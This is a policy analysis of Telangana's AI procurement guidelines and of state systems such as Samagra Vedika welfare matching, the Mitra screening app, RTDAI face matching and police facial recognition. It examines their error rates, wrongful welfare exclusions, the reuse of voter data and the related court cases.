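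The deadlines are the main weakness. Under the order, a product counts as certified if the committee misses the first deadline, and a pilot counts as approved for wider use if it misses the second. This protects small companies from officials who never reply, a real danger for a business with a few months' cash. But an AI system could also reach the public because the committee was too busy to review it in time. Thirty days is a short time to test a medical or welfare system on different groups of people, and a careful committee might miss the deadline because it had found something worth investigating.

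The 2024 strategy describes another route, in which departments first identify important problems and then look for possible solutions from start-ups, larger companies and universities. After tests in a controlled setting, they choose a few products to develop further and try out with users. Finally, the Government of Telangana would invite bids to turn the successful pilots into full products.

| | Draft procurement guidelines | 2018 order, for a unique product | 2024 strategy |
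|---|---|---|---|
| Who starts the process | A department | A start-up | A department |
| Review before the trial | Assessment report and ethics committee | Quality Evaluation Committee | Tests in a controlled setting |
| When the trial takes place | After procurement | Before wider use | Before the tender |
| Competition between suppliers | Technical and financial bids | No tender required | A tender after the pilot |

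The 2024 route has an advantage over the draft guidelines, because officials see a system at work before they commit most of the money. But the company behind the pilot enters the tender with months of experience and local data that its rivals lack, and the department may write the requirements around the product it already knows.

According to the strategy, the pilots are meant to measure effectiveness. Its four steps do not include a risk assessment or an ethics review. The state could combine the two approaches by requiring the nodal agency's report before any pilot that involves the public, and by changing the 2018 order so that AI systems never receive automatic approval.

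### Status in late 2026

The last detailed account describes a final draft awaiting public consultation. The playbook is dated February 2025, but parts of it describe the situation in June 2024, so the department may have finished the draft before February. After the consultation, the government planned to decide how to add the guidelines to its procurement process, probably through a trial. Other states had shown interest in writing similar guidelines.

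The playbook contradicts itself on the consultation. In its general advice, Anthony and colleagues write that the final draft was on the government's website for a month for public comment, but in the chapter on India they write that the consultation will happen soon. Either the consultation took place and nobody updated the chapter, or the general advice describes a plan as if the state had carried it out. There appears to be no public copy of a consultation notice or comments, which makes the second explanation somewhat more likely.

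The draft has taken longer than the 27 months the playbook suggests (12 for drafting, nine for validation and six for approval). By February 2025, 34 months had passed since the Hyderabad workshop, and the approval stage had not begun.

The guidelines had still not appeared when FAIR Forward's *Replication part (3)*, a list of handbooks, came out in 2026. It includes "AI Procurement Guidelines: How to procure responsible AI", due for publication that year. The handbook is for governments and agencies in India, and its entry does not name Telangana. FAIR Forward may have turned the state's draft into a handbook for the whole country, which other states could use but which would not bind Telangana's departments.

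The IT department's list of policies, the Government of Telangana's *Featured Downloads*, has no AI procurement guidelines either. This is weak evidence, because the list is undated, it also omits the 2024 strategy, and its most recent dated entry is from 2023. There is no sign that Telangana had adopted the guidelines by late 2026, although a handbook may have come out in the second half of that year.

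## What Ranjan has said, and what the state's own systems show

In his recorded remarks on AI, Ranjan mostly addressed technologists, business audiences and start-up founders. He talked mainly about data, farming and new companies, and said little about what should happen when a system makes a mistake.

### Public remarks from 2020 to 2025

Telangana had declared 2020 its "Year of AI". That year, Ranjan told data professionals at Indo Data Week, an online conference, that the state had compiled datasets on weather, farm prices and the location of market yards. Telangana Today also quoted him as saying that the state's open data policy "puts responsibility on government, institutions and other stakeholders".

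Ranjan's clearest reference to ethics came in May 2021 at the Indian School of Business, at the launch of that year's AI Index, an annual survey of the field. According to Telangana Today's *AI adoption major focus for Telangana* (2021), he named ethical standards for using data as one aim of the 2020 framework, alongside datasets, skills and infrastructure. The newspaper paraphrased him and gave no detail about the standards. He also said innovators had developed about 80 farm technologies, which the state had passed to its agricultural university for research.

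Ranjan also spoke about farming in November 2023 at ICTforAg, an international conference on digital agriculture. In his abstract for the talk, he wrote that successive national governments had promised to double farmers' income and failed, and that technology could change this.

In January 2024, Al Jazeera published Ranjan's written defence of Samagra Vedika, the state's system for checking who qualifies for welfare. At a national summit later that year, he described how the state buys AI. In September he presented the 2024 strategy at its launch in Hyderabad. The Hindu's *Strategy document to transform Telangana into an AI-powered State unveiled* reported his view that AI nodal officers in every government office would help the state meet its targets, and that the central government had found this difficult to do.

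In Outlook Business' *Telangana IT Secretary Interview*, which is undated but probably from late 2024 or early 2025, Ranjan discussed funding, foreign partnerships and talent for start-ups, but not privacy, bias or accountability. In November 2025, after leaving the IT department, he spoke again about farmers' income at the Earth Summit in Hyderabad. Deccan Chronicle's *Technology Can Help In Doubling Farmers’ Income* reported that the state had identified more than 80 technologies and was testing them on university farms. These may not be the same 80 as in 2021, but he was still describing trials four and a half years later.

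There is little on record from Ranjan about the subjects that matter most for responsible AI. He does not appear to have spoken publicly about facial recognition or about systems that treat some groups worse than others. He spoke most directly about accountability and public trust when defending Samagra Vedika, and there appears to be no comparable statement from 2026.

### 52 use cases and orders without bids

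At the Global IndiaAI Summit 2024, Ranjan said that many governments wanted AI but did not know how to buy it, whereas Telangana had "a tested way of procuring". He cited as evidence the 52 AI use cases that the state had rolled out in four years. Gupta reports in *Telangana is Walking the Talk in AI With 52 Use Cases* that they covered 14 public departments. Ranjan promised start-ups a first work order "possibly without any process", with "no bids or competition".

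There is a good case for such orders, because they spare a new company the months a tender can take and give it a first client to show larger customers.

But without competing bids, officials cannot tell whether another company would have done the job better or more cheaply. They may also choose a company because they know its founders. If nobody outside the department and the company tests the product, the only people judging the project have an interest in calling it a success.

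The 52 use cases, about 13 a year, suggest that departments could get products into use quickly, but they don't resolve these objections. In Gupta's account, Ranjan did not mention how many were still running, how often they made mistakes or how many had replaced something worse.

The offer also conflicts with the draft procurement guidelines, which the same department was preparing at the time. A direct order skips the bidding that the draft requires, and one issued "without any process" would also skip the risk assessment and the ethics review. Even the state's 2018 rules for start-ups still require a committee review and a pilot. Ranjan was addressing start-ups he hoped to attract, so he may have exaggerated how informal the process was.

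The danger depends on the product. Ranjan also mentioned image recognition software to detect poaching, which the state had tried in a couple of wildlife reserves. A false alarm from that software may send a ranger on a wasted trip. A direct order is much harder to justify for software that judges people.

### Mitra and the evidence for it

Mitra, another of Ranjan's examples, is an application that screens young people for risk of drug addiction. A parent or teacher who suspects a problem fills out a 39-point survey. An algorithm then estimates how likely the young person is to become an addict and suggests what to do. Ranjan said the state had begun the project a few months earlier and called the first results "very encouraging". He gave no error rate, number of participants or comparison with a counsellor's judgement.

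A few months is too short to test a forecast like this. Researchers would have to record the scores of several hundred young people, follow them for years and count how many in each risk group became addicted. The early results may have been about something else, such as how many schools used the application or how many families accepted help.

A wrongly low score may persuade worried parents to wait, while a wrongly high one may lead a school to treat a healthy teenager as a future addict. The sandbox test in the draft guidelines could show whether two adults who know the same child get similar scores, but not whether the forecast comes true. It is unclear how the state acquired Mitra or whether anyone tested it in this way.

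### Samagra Vedika: how the matching works

Samagra Vedika combines records from as many as 30 government databases to build a profile of each resident. It does not make predictions. The company Posidex Technologies developed it in 2016 for the Hyderabad police. The state tried it on subsidised food the same year and had extended it to most welfare schemes by 2018, according to Pulitzer Center's *How an Algorithm Denied Food to Thousands of Poor in India’s Telangana* (2024), a copy of the Al Jazeera investigation.

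The same name or address is often spelled differently in Indian databases, so software that looks for identical entries misses many true matches. Amnesty International (2024) described the usual solution, entity resolution. The software first cleans the records and groups those that might belong together, so it doesn't have to compare every possible pair. It then scores each remaining pair for similarity. The state appears to use names, addresses, dates of birth, phone numbers and fathers' names. The software treats pairs that score above a threshold as the same person and joins their records into one profile.

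Fixed rules then apply to the profile. For example, a family that owns a four-wheeled vehicle does not qualify for a food security card, which entitles holders to cheap grain. If the software has matched a family to a stranger's car, the family loses that grain even when the rule is clear and the vehicle register is correct.

This happened to Bismillah Bee, a widow in Hyderabad whose husband, Syed Ali, had pulled a rickshaw. The system confused him with a car owner named Syed Hyder Ali. A charity helped her trace the car's real owner. Officials admitted the error but rejected her application anyway, saying her family earned too much. The journalists found that this was untrue.

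With a lower threshold, the system finds more of the families that own cars, but it also assigns more cars to the wrong people. Amnesty International argued that a government that buys such a system to save money has a reason to set the threshold low. In a presentation to the World Bank, Telangana's IT department put savings first and mentioned false accusations only much later. The presentation does not show where the department set the threshold.

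### Ranjan's defence and the Supreme Court's recheck

Ranjan told Al Jazeera that the old system of in-person checks depended on officials' discretion and had led to corruption. He wrote that Samagra Vedika was a "transparent and accountable method" that citizens appreciated. He said the state had bought it by open tender, as it did other software, and that departments had tested it on samples in various places and found "very high levels of accuracy". He dismissed the concerns about wrongful exclusion as "misgivings".

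His point about corruption is reasonable, since an official who can approve a family at will can also demand a bribe. The claim of transparency is much weaker, because his own department refused to release the source code and data formats under India's right-to-information law on the grounds that Posidex had "rights over" them. That law allows the release of trade secrets when the public interest is strong enough, but Amnesty International found that the department had not considered whether it was. Ranjan also cited an open tender, which is hard to reconcile with his later promise of orders without one.

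A highly accurate system can still wrongly reject many families. The state had earlier claimed that the system assigned a vehicle or house to the wrong person in less than 5 per cent of cases. Suppose hypothetically that it checks 100,000 families, of whom 10,000 own a car, and classifies 95 per cent of each group correctly. It would reject 9,500 car owners but also 4,500 families without a car, so almost a third of its 14,000 rejections would be wrong.

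The best available figures come from a case the activist S. Q. Masood brought on behalf of excluded families. In April 2022 the Supreme Court ordered the state to do field checks on all of the roughly 1.9 million food cards deleted since 2016. The Pulitzer Center article gives the results up to July 2022, the latest that were public when it appeared.

| Stage of the recheck | Number | Share of the row above |
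|---|---|---|
| Cards deleted since 2016 | About 1,900,000 | |
| Applications for verification | 491,899 | 26% |
| Applications processed by July 2022 | 205,734 | 42% |
| Applications approved | 15,471 | 7.5% |

The figures don't establish the journalists' conclusion that the state wrongly rejected at least 7.5 per cent of the cards. Families who knew they qualified were probably more likely to apply, so the share among all deleted cards may be lower. It may also be higher, because some eligible families never heard of the recheck and some officials trusted the database over the evidence in front of them. The figures also don't separate bad matches from other reasons for deleting a card. They do show that more than 15,000 families qualified for food support when officials rechecked their cases.

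According to the investigation, Telangana cancelled more than 1.86 million cards and refused 142,086 new applications between 2014 and 2019 without notifying the families. Samagra Vedika was not used in the food scheme until 2016, so it cannot explain all of these decisions. The journalists have stronger evidence that it caused some of them. They interviewed more than a dozen officials, activists and excluded people, studied bidding records and other documents, and visited three of about ten families named in the court case. All three families had lost food support because of a false match.

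In 2023, Amnesty International planned to measure the errors directly by feeding invented records into EntityMatch, the general Posidex product on which Samagra Vedika is based, and seeing which ones the software joined. It abandoned the audit because access was too expensive. Its report explains how errors can arise but provides no independent error rate. Posidex did not reply to Amnesty's findings before publication.

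Officials had to consult the algorithm, but on paper they made the final decision and could overrule it if they gave reasons and evidence. Bee's case suggests that this protection was weak in practice. The 2020 framework's promise to train officials in the limits of AI addressed this problem. The courts have helped some families one at a time. In November 2023 the Telangana High Court found that Maher Bee, another woman whose family had been linked to a car it did not own, was eligible for a card whenever the state next issued them.

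In January 2024, South First's *Telangana employs same tech to issue new ration cards* (2024) reported that the new Congress administration was still using the same technology to decide who would receive new ration cards.

### Face matching for pensioners

The IT department's own face-matching system raises a different problem, the use of data for a purpose other than the one the state collected it for. BOOM, an Indian fact-checking site, reported that the department developed the system, called Real Time Digital Authentication of Identity (RTDAI), in 2019. Pensioners can take a selfie to prove they are still alive instead of going to an office. The system checks that the photo is genuine and compares it with a stored picture of the same person.

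Some of the stored pictures came from voter records. The Reporters' Collective, a group of investigative journalists, obtained a Posidex invoice for work that included comparing live photographs with those on voter cards. One Posidex executive replied that the government controlled all the data and the company had no access to it. Another said that, as far as he knew, the application used no voter data.

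In September 2025 Telangana's Chief Electoral Officer, C. Sudarshan Reddy, settled part of the dispute by confirming in a letter that the pension service had used the data of 216,488 voters between March 2019 and July 2021. The Reporters' Collective published the letter. The electoral office had approved access to the data for printing voter cards and did not know about the other use. The journalists called the use illegal, but no court appears to have ruled on it. When Reddy asked whether private companies had received the data, the state government did not answer.

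The department published its promises on privacy and the proper use of government data in June 2020, and Ranjan spoke about ethical standards for data in May 2021. Both came during the undisclosed use of voter data. Ranjan headed the department throughout, but none of the reports shows that he approved that use or knew that the electoral office had not been told.

The state also tried RTDAI on voters at ten polling booths in January 2020, and later extended it to college admissions and driving licences. Biometric Update traced the election trial to a discussion at the state's "Year of AI" ceremony, which Ranjan attended with Rama Rao. Ranjan's attendance does not show that he proposed the trial.

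### Police facial recognition and the High Court case

Police use the technology in a riskier way. RTDAI compares a face with one named person's picture, but a police search compares it with a whole database, so there are far more chances of a false match. Officers in Telangana have been able to run such searches since 2018 through a mobile app called TSCOP.

Masood challenged the use of facial recognition in the Telangana High Court after police stopped him on his way home and photographed him without his consent. Bar and Bench dates the stop to May 2019, but The News Minute's *No mass surveillance using facial recognition in Hyderabad, top cop tells HC* gives May 2021, which fits better because officers made him lower his mask. He argued that no law authorised the technology, that the police had not shown it was necessary, and that its errors affect marginalised groups more. He asked the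 court to ban the technology and to suspend its use in the meantime. In January 2022 the court ordered the state to respond.

The Hyderabad police commissioner, C. V. Anand, replied in an affidavit that MediaNama (2023) reviewed that officers used the tool only on people who behaved suspiciously or might be involved in a crime, and compared their photographs with a national database of offenders and missing people. He said the tool could not track the public at large and had no link to the city's cameras, although officers could match camera footage in particular cases. He cited police powers to prevent crime and to collect data on prisoners, and mentioned "adequate safeguards" without describing them. The Internet Freedom Foundation, a digital rights group that supported Masood, objected that the law on prisoners did not cover people who had been neither arrested nor convicted.

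The High Court does not appear to have ruled by late 2026, and the affidavit is the last known step in the case. The police have since moved well beyond what the affidavit described. Farooq (2026) reports in *Hyderabad Police To Roll Out AI Command Centres* that in August 2026 a later commissioner, V. C. Sajjanar, announced vehicles that would count crowds and use facial recognition to pick out offenders at rallies, religious processions and protests. To find one offender in a live crowd, the software has to scan the faces of people whom nobody suspects. If it wrongly flagged one person in a thousand, a procession of 20,000 would produce about 20 false alarms.

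In October 2026 Anand, by then head of the state police, launched a mobile app that searches more than 980,000 photographs in about 15 seconds. MK reported these figures in *Telangana DGP launches CID portal, jail-release tracker and face-recognition app* but gave no error rate. Deccan Chronicle's *Hyderabad Police Stations To Turn Smart With Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that the Hyderabad police also planned to try five AI features at Panjagutta police station from December.

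The Supreme Court may rule on the legal basis for police facial recognition before the Telangana High Court does. *Supreme Court Agrees To Hear MP's Plea* (Shrivastava, 2026) reports that on 13 August 2026 the Court agreed to hear a petition by A. A. Rahim, a member of parliament, against police use of the technology at protest sites. The case concerns the Delhi police, but a ruling on the legal basis would bind the Telangana High Court too.
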